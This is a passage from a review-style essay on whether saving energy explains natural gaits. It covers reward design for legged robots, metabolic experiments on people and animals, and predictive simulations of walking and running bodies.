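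These results show that a gait change need not save energy. They are weaker evidence that energy is secondary in general, because the terrain limited which gaits the robot could use. Shafiee and colleagues call the importance of viability in this task unsurprising, and note that other gaps would probably favour other gaits. The reported rise in cost of transport is also relative to trotting on flat ground, so pronking may still have used the least energy of any way to cross the gaps. With no weight on viability, the robot stood still, which suggests that this term rewarded progress as well as staying upright.

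### How recent projects get natural gaits

Lin and colleagues trained humanoids to run without any torque or energy term in the reward. They started from a policy that could already walk at up to 1 m/s and kept it fixed. A new policy runs the old one's internal clock at several speeds, up to twice the original, and learns how to blend the resulting actions for each commanded speed. Another network adds corrections.

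The reward treats each leg as a spring to turn faster stepping into running. It increases when a leg shortens under load, when the leg rebounds, when a foot lands with little horizontal speed, and while both feet are in the air. A single policy for each robot, trained on commanded speeds of up to 2.2 m/s, went from walking to jogging and running as the commanded speed rose.

Lin and colleagues also compared this with a set of policies trained with an energy penalty for different speeds, modelled on Fu and colleagues' method. Those policies used little energy but hardly ever left the ground, and they followed commands less accurately at high speeds. The lack of flight is weak evidence of a fault, since only Lin and colleagues' reward encouraged flight. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence, although a lighter energy penalty might have reduced it.

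Xing and colleagues' method for the Go2 relies on the model predictive controller that supplies the recordings to specify the gait. That controller has its own costs, including penalties on torque and ground force. Its designers also set it to trot at two steps a second, with a step height of 6.5 cm and each foot on the ground half the time.

The resulting policy used lower torques on average than policies trained with either the 21-term reward, which had no torque penalty, or a motion prior trained on the same recordings. The energy cost, foot-height target and footfall pattern are in the controller's objective instead of the reward, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires someone to specify the gait. The method is convenient when a good controller already exists, and setting one up took them less than half a day per experiment. However, mixing recordings from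 widely different speeds did not always preserve a clean gait.

### Energy as the principle or as one preference

Some of this evidence fits the view that saving energy is the principle behind natural gaits, and that the other terms correct for faults in the simulator, the energy formula or the training. Slipping feet and hard landings waste energy, so a perfect energy measure would penalize them to some extent. Extra terms can also raise the robot's energy use, as Kordos and colleagues' rules about foot timing did.

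The opposing view is that energy is one fairly weak preference among several. Margolis and Agrawal's free policy wasted energy despite a torque penalty, and Lin and colleagues' humanoids learned to run without any energy term. Someone who favours the energy principle can blame the first result on a light penalty or poor training. Foot height is harder to explain this way, because on a flat floor a more accurate or heavier energy cost would only strengthen the incentive to drag the feet.

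The evidence better supports a more modest energy principle, that a good gait uses little energy compared with other gaits that stay upright, avoid damaging the hardware and cope with the ground the robot will meet. Energy matters most when several gaits meet those requirements. The energy penalty could change the gait in Kordos and colleagues' work because their limits did not fix the footfall pattern. Xing and colleagues' controller had to trot, so its torque penalty could only reduce the energy used in trotting.

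## Whether people and animals move to save energy

If living bodies choose their gaits to save energy, an energy cost does more than make a robot's battery last longer. It also imitates one of the causes of natural gaits. Researchers make three separate claims about this, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the others:

- Preferred gaits are cheap. People and animals use less energy moving as they choose than they would if they moved a little differently.
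- Evolution made them cheap, by shaping bodies and inherited reflexes.
- The nervous system minimizes energy as the body moves, and changes the gait when the costs change.

A person could inherit a cheap gait, or settle into one through years of practice, without any part of the nervous system sensing energy.

### How researchers measure the cost of a gait

At moderate effort, muscles get nearly all their energy from reactions that consume oxygen, so researchers can estimate energy use by measuring how much oxygen a body takes from the air. In *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018) put opossums and capuchin monkeys in a clear chamber over a treadmill and converted each millilitre of oxygen they consumed to 20.1 joules. At that rate, a body that consumes one litre of oxygen a minute uses 335 watts.

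The researcher first lets the person or animal move freely and records the preferred speed or step rate, then uses a treadmill, metronome or visual display to impose higher and lower values. Each bout usually lasts at least five minutes for people, because oxygen use takes time to settle. The researcher then plots energy use against the imposed values and checks whether it is lowest at the preferred value. To compare two gaits at the same speed, the researcher also has to train animals to keep up a gait when they would normally switch.

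This method averages over minutes of steady movement, so it can't measure the energy used in a single step. For short manoeuvres, researchers have to estimate energy use from the body's motion or a model.

### Preferred speeds in horses and people

The classic animal study is Hoyt and Taylor (1981). Taylor (1985), in *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion*, reports that horses moving along the ground chose the speeds within each gait that used the least energy per metre, and that going faster or slower used significantly more. This minimum was the same for the walk, trot and gallop, so a horse could cover a kilometre with the same energy at three quite different speeds, but needed more at the speeds in between. Taylor also cites observations that African plains animals use only narrow ranges of speed within each gait, although on a treadmill they can sustain speeds that differ two-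 to three-fold.

In 1958, Ralston was among the first to show that people prefer to walk at the speed that minimizes their gross cost of transport, according to *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, a review by McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025). Gross cost includes the energy the body would use at rest, which net cost leaves out.

Gross and net energy use per metre are lowest at different speeds. Suppose a person uses 1.2 watts per kilogram at rest and 2 + 1.3v² watts per kilogram when walking at v metres per second. The gross energy use per metre is 2/v + 1.3v, and the net energy use is 0.8/v + 1.3v.

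| Speed (m/s) | Gross cost (J/kg per metre) | Net cost (J/kg per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.54 | 2.04 |
| 1.0 | 3.30 | 2.10 |
| 1.25 | 3.23 | 2.27 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 2.48 |

In this example, gross cost is lowest at about 1.24 m/s and net cost at about 0.78 m/s. The two costs differ by 1.2/v, so the gap is largest at slow speeds. *Economical Speed and Energetically Optimal Transition Speed* (Abe, Fukuoka and Horiuchi, 2015) reports this pattern in 11 trained athletes. Subtracting the oxygen the athletes used while standing changed the cost more at slower walking speeds, and made no significant difference when they ran faster than 9.4 km/h.

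The right measure depends on what the walker needs to save. Someone who has to cover a set distance and then rests for the remainder of the day uses resting energy all day at any speed, so only net cost matters. Someone who has to walk as far as possible on a fixed store of food should minimize gross cost, because a slower walk spends more of the store on resting functions. (McAllister and colleagues, summarizing an argument by Srinivasan, pair the measures with these situations the other way round, which the arithmetic does not support.)

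Experiments have not settled which measure people minimize. In most, preferred walking speed matched the speed that minimizes gross cost, but in some it matched the speed that minimizes net cost. Outside the laboratory, records from thousands of recreational runners fit net cost, while a study of everyday walking fit gross cost. McAllister and colleagues point out that two possible optima and noisy measurements make it easy to call a wide range of speeds optimal. In the example above, walking at 1 m/s is within 3% of the minimum on both measures.

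Experiments on step rate and step width avoid this problem. At a fixed speed, resting energy adds the same amount to every step rate and width, so gross and net energy use have the same minimum. The step rates and widths people prefer match those that use the least energy. In simple models of walking, there is a most efficient step rate because quick, short steps lose less energy when the foot lands, but swinging the legs faster takes more.

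Speed affects the energy needed to run a given distance much less than the energy needed to walk it. From the 1960s, researchers thought that running took about the same energy per distance at any speed. More careful measurements have since found a shallow minimum near the pace runners say they could comfortably hold for an hour.

Strong evidence supports the claim that preferred gaits use little energy during steady movement on level ground. But this doesn't show that people and animals choose those gaits to save energy. *Walking around the preferred speed* (2024) lists other things that earlier studies found to be best at the preferred walking speed, including perceived exertion, stability and cognitive function, so a walker who cared only about stability might choose the same speed.

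### Changing which gait is cheapest

A stronger test is to change which gait uses the least energy and see whether people switch to it. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) did this in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, using motorized braces that resisted knee bending. In one condition, resistance increased with step rate, so slower steps used the least energy. In the other, resistance decreased with step rate, so quicker steps used the least energy. Participants walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s, a speed at which they normally took about 1.8 steps a second.

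For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, they did not adapt. They then spent 15 minutes trying a wide range of step rates, partly on their own and partly to a metronome. When they could choose their step rate again, they moved toward the new optimum. On average, they lowered their step rate by 5.7% when slower steps took the least energy and raised it by 6.9% when quicker steps did. These changes reduced energy use by 8.1% and 4.0%, respectively, compared with walking at the old step rate against the same resistance.

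People might have been avoiding the resistance rather than saving energy, so Selinger and colleagues made sure that the step rate that used the least energy was not the one with the least resistance. When a metronome held participants at a low-resistance step rate and then stopped, they accepted more resistance to return to the step rate that used less energy. They returned within seconds, which suggests that they had learned this step rate and did not have to search for it again. After the resistance was removed, they kept their new step rate for several minutes, even though it no longer used the least energy.

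Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019) examined why people needed prompting in a follow-up experiment, *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*. They gave 36 people the version in which slower steps took the least energy. Only six adapted without guidance. Even before the resistance came on, those six had varied their step rates more from step to step than the others had (1.5% against 1.1%). The others then walked at various step rates, with short periods of free choice in between. The table shows their first free choice after each kind of experience.

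| Experience | Step rate chosen |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes of resistance, no guidance | 6 of 36 people slowed, by 8.0% on average |
| Metronome 15% below the usual rate | 6.6% below the usual rate |
| Metronome 10% above the usual rate | Back to about the usual rate |
| Metronome moving through the whole range and ending at the usual rate | No change |

The second and third rows come from only four and five people. These results suggest that having just walked in a lower-energy gait mattered, rather than having tried many gaits. The people in the second row had not yet experienced the new optimum, and they approached it gradually from below over roughly 20 steps, as expected from a search that makes small changes and keeps those that save energy.

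Selinger and colleagues modelled this search with reinforcement learning. The model stores a predicted cost Q for each of 35 step rates and usually chooses the lowest. After each step, it updates the prediction for the step rate a that it used:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the energy use it measured, with some error, and α is the learning rate, which they set to 0.5. In the model, turning on the resistance raises energy use at the usual step rate from 1 to 1.25. The step rate that uses the least energy moves to 8.3% below the usual one, where energy use is about 1.18.

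This version would adapt without prompting. Once its predicted energy use for the usual step rate rose, the predictions for nearby rates would still be lower, so the model would try those. Most people did not adapt on their own, so a second version adds the increase to the predicted energy use of every step rate, as though walking in general had become harder. It starts to search only after a gait uses less energy than predicted.

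The model also shows why normal variation in step rate may not be enough to start the search. Slowing by 1.1% would save about 1.4% of the energy, which is less than the 2% error the model assumes in measurements of the energy used per step. Noise can mask a small saving for a walker, just as it can mask a light energy penalty for a learning algorithm.

Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) applied the same approach to step width, and people again moved toward the width that used the least energy. In another experiment, treadmill speed depended on how unequal a person's left and right steps were, so that a lopsided gait used the least energy. People gave up their symmetrical gait to save energy. When the same team made symmetrical walking take less energy for people who had had a stroke, most walked more symmetrically. However, McAllister and colleagues report less clear results when people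 walked over ground at varying speeds, or when forces at the waist changed energy use more dramatically.

These experiments are good evidence that people can adjust their gait within minutes to save energy. They also show that people can keep using a gait when a slightly different one would use less energy.

### When horses start to gallop

Hoyt and Taylor had also concluded that horses change gait to save energy, because the changes occurred near the speeds at which the two gaits took equal energy. But in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses*, Farley and Taylor (1991) found that horses began to gallop at a speed where galloping took more energy than trotting but reduced the peak forces on muscles, tendons and bones. When the horses carried weights, they switched at a lower speed but at the same force. Farley and Taylor concluded that a critical force triggers the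 switch, presumably because lower forces reduce the chance of injury.

A drop in force is plausible even though the animal is speeding up. Taylor had earlier reported that the peak force under a dog rose to 2.5 times its body weight in a fast trot, then fell to 1.5 times when the dog changed to a slow gallop.

Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2003) repeated the comparison in *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition* and got the opposite result on energy. They measured the fastest speed at which each horse would trot for a minute without changing gait and the slowest at which it would gallop for a minute. They then trained the horses to trot and gallop beyond those limits so that they could measure both gaits at the same speeds.

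| Slope | Fastest steady trot (m/s) | Trot and gallop cost the same (m/s) | Slowest steady gallop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5.09 | 5.11 | 5.71 |
| 10% uphill | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.98 |

The horses stopped trotting steadily at almost exactly the speed where galloping began to take less energy than trotting, both on the level and uphill. The uphill result is also evidence against the force explanation. Trotting uphill should not increase the total force on the legs, so if force triggered the switch, horses should switch at the same speed on both slopes. This argument relies on an assumption about the forces, which the researchers did not measure, and a slope may shift load from the front legs to the hind legs.

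Wickler and colleagues were puzzled by the disagreement with Farley and Taylor. Farley and Taylor used 140 kg ponies instead of 467 kg horses and changed the treadmill speed differently, but neither difference seems large enough to reverse the result. Energy doesn't fully explain the new data either. At speeds between their fastest steady trot and slowest steady gallop, the horses kept switching gaits. Galloping had both lower energy use and lower forces, so something else must have been sending them back to a trot.

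Granatosky and colleagues propose that animals change gait when their strides become irregular. Stride times may vary more near a change of gait, and irregular strides could lead to a stumble. They compared this explanation with energy saving in nine species of mammals and birds, from water rats to ostriches, at the switch from walking to a faster gait. Energy savings did not predict when the animals switched, but the data on stride variation supported the proposal. Shafiee and colleagues also list keeping strides regular as a possible reason for changing gait.

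Granatosky and colleagues' test of energy was rougher than the test of horses on a treadmill. For six species, they reconstructed the data from published figures and summaries. The energy curves for the two gaits often did not cross in dogs and mink, so they used the speed at which the gaits used the most similar amounts of energy. Energy could still be important if their conclusion is right, because changing gait may usually save energy even if the animal uses another signal to decide when to change.

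### Walking, running and the value of time

People on a treadmill change from walking to running at around 2 m/s. In most studies, when the treadmill gradually speeds up, they start running about 5% below the speed at which running starts to use less energy than walking. Switching early wastes only 1 to 2% of their energy, and it may be specific to treadmills, since researchers have not found it when people move over ground. *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures* (2025) notes that people have little practice on treadmills and may need experience to find the best switching speed.

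People asked to cover a distance over ground in a set time often alternate between walking and running when their average speed must be between about 2 and 3 m/s. This can save energy. Suppose that walking takes 2 + 1.3v² watts per kilogram and running takes 4v, where v is speed in m/s. At a steady 2.4 m/s, walking uses 9.5 W/kg and running uses 9.6. Walking at 1.8 m/s for half the time and running at 3 m/s for the other half gives the same average speed but uses only 9.1 W/kg. McAllister and colleagues report that a mixture still uses the least energy after including the energy needed to change speed.

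Energy alone is less successful at explaining short walks and hurried ones. People setting off from rest speed up gradually and slow down gradually before stopping. Some habitually walk faster than others, and people walk faster when commuting. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, argue that realistic walking must depend on more than energy. Their model also gives time a cost, so that a person minimizes

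energy used + c × time taken

where c is the amount of energy the person would spend to save a second. In the earlier walking example, a cost of c per kilogram moves the best speed from √(2/1.3) to √((2 + c)/1.3). If c is 1 W/kg, the speed rises from 1.24 to about 1.52 m/s.

If people also value time, their preferred walking speed alone can't show whether they minimize gross or net energy cost. Someone who minimized net cost but valued time at 1.2 W/kg would walk at exactly the speed that minimizes gross cost, because 1.2 W/kg is the resting metabolic rate that net cost leaves out.

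### Cycling, downhill walking and crouching

Cycling is the clearest everyday exception to the rule that people prefer movements that use little energy. In one experiment, people pedalled a stationary bicycle at 200 watts and chose a cadence they could comfortably hold for more than an hour. They chose a cadence about twice the most economical one, but this increased their energy use by only about 5%. Faster pedalling may reduce the forces on the pedals and joints, or keep individual muscles from tiring. Cycling is also too recent for people to have evolved for it. Over longer rides, the preferred and most economical cadences move closer together, perhaps because energy matters more as a ride goes on, or because people slowly find the more economical cadence.

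Walking downhill is another exception. People use less energy when an experimenter tells them to walk in a relaxed way, letting gravity do more of the work. No known instruction has this effect on healthy people walking on level ground. A model of downhill walking suggests that the relaxed gait is less stable, so people probably use the extra energy to reduce the risk of falling.

People may choose how to walk to avoid straining particular muscles. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) asked ten people to choose between walking in a crouch on a level treadmill and walking upright up a slope. To enforce the crouch, a screen showed each person's silhouette beneath a virtual ceiling at 93% of their standing height. The slopes ranged from 0 to 24%, and each person walked at their preferred speed for crouching.

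Everyone chose the slope over the crouch at gradients up to 12%. Seven people still did at 18%, and nobody did at 24%. McDonald and colleagues recorded electrical activity from seven leg muscles to measure activation, meaning how much of a muscle is active. For seven people, the steepest slope they accepted took more energy but less muscle activation than the crouch. They used 19% more energy on average to avoid crouching.

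### Energy or muscle activation

The crouching experiment bears on a long-running dispute over what the nervous system minimizes. Some researchers argue that it minimizes muscle activation and that low energy use is a by-product. Many of the computer models that reproduce human gait well also minimize activation. But activation, like motor energy, has several formulas. McDonald and colleagues used versions of

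activation cost = (w₁A₁ᵖ + w₂A₂ᵖ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where A is a muscle's activation, w is its weight in the total and p is a power. With p = 1 and weights equal to muscle volume, the formula estimates total effort and should roughly follow energy use. With equal weights and p = 2, it penalizes high activation in any one muscle, which causes fatigue.

These versions can give different rankings. Suppose a large muscle has three times the volume of a small one, and they can do a task either with both at an activation of 0.4 or with the large muscle at 0.2 and the small one at 0.8. Total effort is lower for the uneven split (0.35 against 0.40), but mean squared activation is lower for the even split (0.16 against 0.34). A penalty on squared torque likewise favours sharing work between motors, because squaring weights large values more heavily.

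Crouching puts a heavy load on the muscles that straighten the knee. Among the seven people with a clear trade-off, mean squared activation was 66% higher in the crouch than on the slope they chose. At the gradient where people preferred to crouch, the difference in activation was no longer significant, and crouching saved energy. This is consistent with people avoiding muscle overload first and saving energy when the two goals don't conflict.

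But total effort was also 23% higher in the crouch. If the nervous system estimates energy from total activation, it would have wrongly concluded that the crouch used more energy and made the same choice. People in the experiment did not minimize their actual energy use, but they may have been trying to.

The conditions may also have favoured the slope. People had only three minutes to compare the options, while Selinger's participants needed longer to adapt to a new cost. Walking uphill is also more familiar than walking under a virtual ceiling. McAllister and colleagues add that deliberate choices may differ from the unnoticed adaptation in the energy experiments. They conclude that it remains unclear whether people minimize activation as a way of estimating energy or as a separate goal. Selinger is an author of both the review and several of the main experiments supporting energy, but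 the review does not settle this question in favour of energy.

### How a body might sense energy

If the nervous system minimizes energy as the body moves, it needs a signal of how much energy a gait uses. Sensors in the arteries and brainstem detect oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, but they take around 10 to 20 seconds to respond. Selinger's participants returned to their new gait faster than that.

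A direct test also gave evidence against a role for these sensors. Researchers changed the gases people breathed according to their step rate, so that an unusual step rate produced the blood gases of easy exercise. The energy that step rate actually required did not change. People kept their normal step rate, even though it now made them breathe much harder and feel more exertion. The blood sensors may still contribute when their signals match those from the muscles.

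Sensors in the muscles detect force and stretch within tens of milliseconds, and the body could use their signals to estimate mechanical work. When researchers disturbed these signals by vibrating the Achilles tendons, people took longer to settle into a steady gait after a small change of slope. But energy use changed by only about 1.2%, so the role of these sensors is uncertain.

How hard a movement feels can be a poor guide to how much energy it uses. Granatosky and colleagues cite an experiment in which people walked and ran at the speed where they preferred to start running. They reported 26.2% less exertion when running than when walking, but used about 16% more energy.

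People can also judge by sight how much energy a movement will take. Daniels and Burn (2023), in *Human locomotion over obstacles reveals real-time prediction of energy expenditure*, had 13 people cross holes of 25 sizes in a walkway. Participants could step over the hole or step down into it and up again, and they had to decide before reaching it. The relative energy needed for the whole crossing predicted their choice.

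Daniels and Burn calculated mechanical energy from the motion of the body, because oxygen measurements are too slow for a manoeuvre lasting a few steps. People have climbed steps and crossed gaps all their lives, so they could be following a learned rule about which holes to step over, without estimating the energy each time. The experiment shows that people can choose a movement that uses less energy in advance, but not how they identify it.

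### What evolution and practice contribute

The claim that evolution made preferred gaits energy-efficient is the hardest to test. Researchers can't rerun evolution, and measurements of energy use can't show whether a gait became efficient over millions of years or during childhood. McAllister and colleagues cite evidence that changes in body shape and inherited neural circuits partly explain why preferred gaits use little energy. They treat lifelong practice as another possible cause. Some evidence suggests that the most efficient speed is more distinct in experienced runners than in beginners, but McAllister and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether training is the cause.

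The usual evolutionary argument for saving energy is reasonable, but it supports other costs too and does not show that energy was the most important. Food was often scarce, so animals that wasted less energy were more likely to survive. Survival also depended on not falling, not breaking a leg and not exhausting a muscle during a long hunt. McDonald and colleagues make the last point in arguing for fatigue as a cost.

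Muscles and tendons store energy as they stretch and return some of it as they shorten, which makes some rhythms easier to sustain than others. Taylor compared three hopping rates in a 69 kg person and calculated the smallest share of the work that elastic energy could have supplied.

| Hops per second | Mechanical energy per hop (J) | Metabolic energy supplied to the muscles per hop (J) | Minimum elastic share |
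|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 137 | 137 | 0% |
| 1.83 (natural rate) | 120 | 68 | 43% |
| 2.23 | 76 | 54 | 29% |

At the natural rate, elastic energy supplied at least 43% of the work. At the slow rate, the energy stored on landing turned to heat before the person could use it, and the muscles needed twice as much metabolic energy per hop. Hopping 2.23 times a second, at 54 J per hop, took slightly less power than the natural rate, about 120 watts compared with 124. Still, the comparison shows how a body's structure can make one way of moving take much less energy than another before the nervous system does any optimizing.

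### What this means for a trained agent

People and animals use extra energy to save time, stay stable or protect their muscles, and possibly to limit the forces on their legs. The extra terms that robot designers add to rewards often serve similar purposes, and a progress reward in effect puts a value on time. So a reward with many terms doesn't necessarily mean that the energy term is wrong. People and animals also weigh these goals differently as the situation changes, as when someone hurries to catch a bus, while the weights in most rewards stay fixed once training ends.

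In the knee-brace experiments, people already knew how to walk, and they changed their step rate by a few percent. A policy that starts from random movements has to discover walking first, and an energy cost can make that harder. The human results are therefore better evidence for using an energy cost to refine a gait than to find one. Even with a lifetime of walking practice, 30 of 36 people kept a wasteful step rate until they had tried one that used less energy.

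The gait that uses the least energy also depends on the body. Most robots' legs lack tendons that return energy, which may be why Choi and colleagues' humanoid did so little of its work at the ankle. Training with a perfect energy cost would produce the most efficient gait for the robot's own body, which might not look like an animal's.

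## Computer models of bodies that minimise effort

Researchers can remove the tendons from a computer model of a person, or make it walk so as to save energy and nothing else, neither of which is possible in an experiment on a real person. They choose a body, a speed and a quantity to minimise, such as energy use, and the computer searches for the repeating motion that minimises it. They compare that motion with recordings of people or animals only after the search. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, call this predictive simulation. Inverse simulation starts from a recorded movement and estimates the forces behind it.

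The search doesn't track recorded motion, so a close match to a real gait suggests that the cost function resembles whatever shaped that gait. The evidence is weaker when researchers used human or animal data to choose the weights in the cost function, as several did.

### Why walking and running save work

*Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running* (Srinivasan and Ruina, 2006) models a person as a point mass on two massless legs that can lengthen and shorten. The legs have no springs and can push with any pattern of force, so infinitely many gaits are possible. The optimisation minimises the positive work the legs do, divided by body weight and distance.

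Even this small model could minimise effort in unrealistic ways. If the legs could be any length, they would grow until the body rolled along like a giant spoked wheel. If the step length were not fixed, the steps would shrink toward zero, because swinging a massless leg takes no energy. If the speed were not fixed, the body would stand on one leg in the middle of a step. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore capped the leg length, fixed the step length and speed, and repeated the search for many combinations of the two.

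At low speeds, the gait that used the least energy was a walk, with the body swinging over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. At high speeds it was a run, with brief bounces between flights. At intermediate speeds it was a gait called pendular running, which has both a straight-legged swing and a flight.

A leg does work only when it pushes while changing length. In the pendulum swing the leg pushes but keeps the same length, and in flight it doesn't push at all, so neither takes any work. The work is all in the short moments when the body changes direction. In a walk, those moments go as follows:

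1. At the end of each swing, the body is moving forward and downward.
2. The back leg pushes off, which turns the motion horizontal. This is the only positive work in the step.
3. The front foot lands, and its leg turns the motion upward into the next swing. This collision absorbs as much energy as the push-off supplied.

Walking takes less energy when the back foot pushes off just before the front foot lands than when it pushes off afterwards. For a person with legs 0.9 metres long who takes steps of 0.68 metres and is moving at 1.25 m/s at the end of the swing, pushing off first takes about 0.13 J per kilogram of body mass. If the front foot landed first, the collision would have to turn the body's motion through twice the angle, and replacing the lost energy would take about 0.38 J per kilogram.

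A runner instead has to replace the energy of each fall, which is lost on landing. For a given step length, a faster run has shorter flights and smaller falls, so this loss is smaller. A walker's collisions lose more energy as speed rises. For short steps, Srinivasan and Ruina's formulas reduce to simple multiples of the energy needed for a level walk, in which the body stays at a constant height.

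| Froude number | Pendulum walk | Level walk | Bouncing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Not possible | 1 | 0.5 |

Walking with the body at a constant height requires the leg to shorten and lengthen under load throughout the step, even though the gait looks smooth and effortless. It was never the gait that used the least energy in the model, and experiments have found that people also use more energy when they walk this way.

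As steps get longer, walking stops being the gait that uses the least energy at a lower speed. People typically switch to a run at a Froude number of about 0.42, taking steps nearly as long as their legs, which is close to the point where walking stops being optimal in the model. The match is impressive for a model with no adjustable numbers. Srinivasan and Ruina also argue that leaving out leg swing and tendons may matter little. If the energy needed to swing a leg depends only on speed and step length, it adds the same amount to every gait being compared. If tendons return a fixed share of the work, they reduce the energy every gait uses by the same proportion. Real legs may not meet either condition.

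*Inverted pendular running* (Usherwood, 2010) reported that birds use pendular running between walking and running. The prediction of this gait, made four years earlier, had looked like a failure because people make little use of it.

### What makes the forces smooth

The model's worst fault is the leg forces it predicts. To minimize work, the legs have to push infinitely hard for an infinitely short time. This is the bang-bang control described earlier for motors. Srinivasan and Ruina found it by the same mathematical argument, which shows that the best leg force is either zero or the maximum, except during the pendulum swing. Human leg forces peak at roughly the same points, twice per step in walking and once in running, but the peaks are low and rounded.

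Rebula and Kuo (2015), in *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion*, kept nearly the same body and added a second cost:

total cost = (1 − α) × work + α × force cost

They tried two penalties, one on large forces and one on rapid changes in force. Penalizing large forces lowered the peaks but left sudden jumps, because that penalty is smallest when the force switches on at once and holds steady. Penalizing rapid changes produced rounded peaks much like a person's. With α adjusted for each gait, the forces closely matched human data in walking (R² = 0.96) and running (R² = 0.92), where an R² of 1 would be a perfect match.

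Neither penalty was enough on its own. When the model penalised only changes in force, the body moved along a nearly level path with both feet on the ground almost all the time, and the legs worked against each other.

This doesn't explain why people avoid sudden forces. They might do so to save energy, since experiments suggest that rapidly changing a muscle's force takes energy beyond the work it does. They might also be avoiding discomfort or injury. When people land from a jump, they bend their knees to soften the impact, even though standing up again takes extra work. Or soft tissue may blur the peaks in force. Rebula and Kuo doubt that this is the whole explanation, because in informal tests people could easily walk more stiffly when asked to. Robot designers who penalize jerky commands and hard landings may be copying a preference of human walkers, whatever its cause.

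### Four legs and 5,040 footfall orders

Four legs allow 5,040 footfall sequences, but by the mid-1970s researchers had reported animals using only 21. Polet and Bertram (2019), in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking, two-beat running, and pseudo-elastic actuation*, asked whether energy could explain why animals use so few. Their model has two point masses, one at the shoulders and one at the hips, joined by a rigid trunk and supported by four massless legs. It moves in the way that minimises work plus a penalty on rapid changes in force.

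Polet and Bertram gave the model the proportions of real dogs and their stride lengths at each speed, but did not specify the order of its footfalls. They set the weight of the force penalty once, using data from a walking Dalmatian. For each speed, they ran the search 250 to 1,000 times from random starting points and kept the result that required the least effort.

In the model, the gait that took the least effort was a four-beat walk at low speeds and a two-beat trot at moderate speeds. The change came at a Froude number between 0.42 and 0.49. Dogs become more likely to trot than walk at about 0.64, although some choose to trot from about 0.42. The timing of the feet was also roughly right. In the model's walk, a front foot landed about a quarter of a stride after the hind foot on the same side, compared with 0.16 of a stride in dogs. The model moves only in a vertical plane, so it can't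 distinguish a trot from a pace, or one order of footfalls in a walk from its mirror image, but that still leaves 2,352 distinct sequences.

The legs also behaved like springs, pushing harder the more they shortened, although the model has no springs. Polet and Bertram explain this as a compromise between doing little work and changing force slowly. A spring-like leg in an animal therefore does not prove that its tendons save energy.

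The search never selected a gallop, even at speeds well above those at which dogs start to gallop. At a Froude number of about 7.8, the best gallop took 3% more effort than the best trot. The model's trunk may be the reason, since in other models galloping takes the least effort at high speeds when the spine can bend and spring back. Most robots have rigid trunks, which may be why the robots described earlier reached high speeds by trotting or bouncing. If so, a better energy cost probably would not make them gallop.

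At high speeds, very different footfall orders use almost the same amount of energy, so minimising energy does little to determine the gait. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that their simulated quadruped trotted or galloped at 7 m/s depending on the random seed. Many of Polet and Bertram's searches also ended in local optima, including bounds, pronks and gaits that used fewer than four legs. They could discard these because they had hundreds of other results to choose from. A robotics project that trains only a few seeds may have no better gait to choose.

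### Muscles and the bent knee

These models represent each leg as a single strut. A human leg has a knee and far more muscles than it needs to move its joints, so in a model with realistic legs, minimising effort has to determine which muscles share the load as well as how the body moves.

*Dynamic Optimization of Human Walking* (Anderson and Pandy, 2001) minimized metabolic energy per metre in a three-dimensional model of the body with 54 muscles. The resulting gait had the main features of normal walking, which supported the view that people walk in a way that saves energy.

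Ackermann and van den Bogert (2010) complicated that view in *Optimality principles for model-based prediction of human gait*. They used the same two-dimensional model of a body with muscles throughout and changed only the effort formula. Formulas that approximate energy use produced a walk with a straight knee while the foot was on the ground. Formulas that approximate fatigue, by penalizing high activation in any one muscle, produced the slight bend that people have. Whether the gait looked human thus depended on which of two reasonable definitions of effort they used. The result agrees with the experiment by McDonald and colleagues, in which people used extra energy to avoid overloading their muscles.

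One response is to combine the costs. In *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, Falisse and colleagues (2019) found a mixture of energy and muscle effort that produced realistic walking. Simulations using the same mixture also predicted the change from walking to running, and some of the ways weak muscles or an artificial leg alter gait.

Another limitation is that minimising effort selects a single pattern of muscle activity for a given movement, which may not be the one the nervous system uses. Lee and colleagues note that patterns predicted this way often correlate only weakly with electrical recordings from people's muscles.

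### Learning to walk with muscles

The searches described so far plan one stride in advance. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that can also respond to a stumble, but it is harder to apply to muscles. If a policy explores by varying each muscle's signal at random, the effects largely cancel out at the joints, and the body hardly moves.

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, trained policies for four simulated bodies with 18 to 90 muscles, without showing them any recorded motion. Their reward was

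r = speed reward − effort − pain

The speed reward rises to 1 at 1.2 m/s and stays there. The effort term adds up the cube of each muscle's activation, with smaller penalties for abrupt changes in the muscle signals and for the number of muscles in use. Because of the cube, it is closer to a measure of muscle fatigue than of energy use. The "pain" term penalizes pushing a joint past its limit and landing with a force above 1.2 times body weight.

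The pain term prevents a policy from reducing muscle activity by locking the knee backward and letting the joint's limit carry the weight. An energy cost would encourage this, since a joint limit uses no energy.

As in the robot experiments, a heavy effort cost from the start of training made learning collapse, probably because standing still already earns about 0.24 of the speed reward. Schumacher and colleagues therefore let the weight on effort depend on how well the policy was doing. The earlier version of the work, *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023), gives the rule:

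1. Start with a weight of zero, and keep a running average of the speed reward earned per episode.
2. While the average stays above a threshold, raise the weight by a small amount after each episode.
3. If the average falls below the threshold, lower the weight by the same amount.
4. Each time the average has only recently recovered, make the amount 10% smaller.

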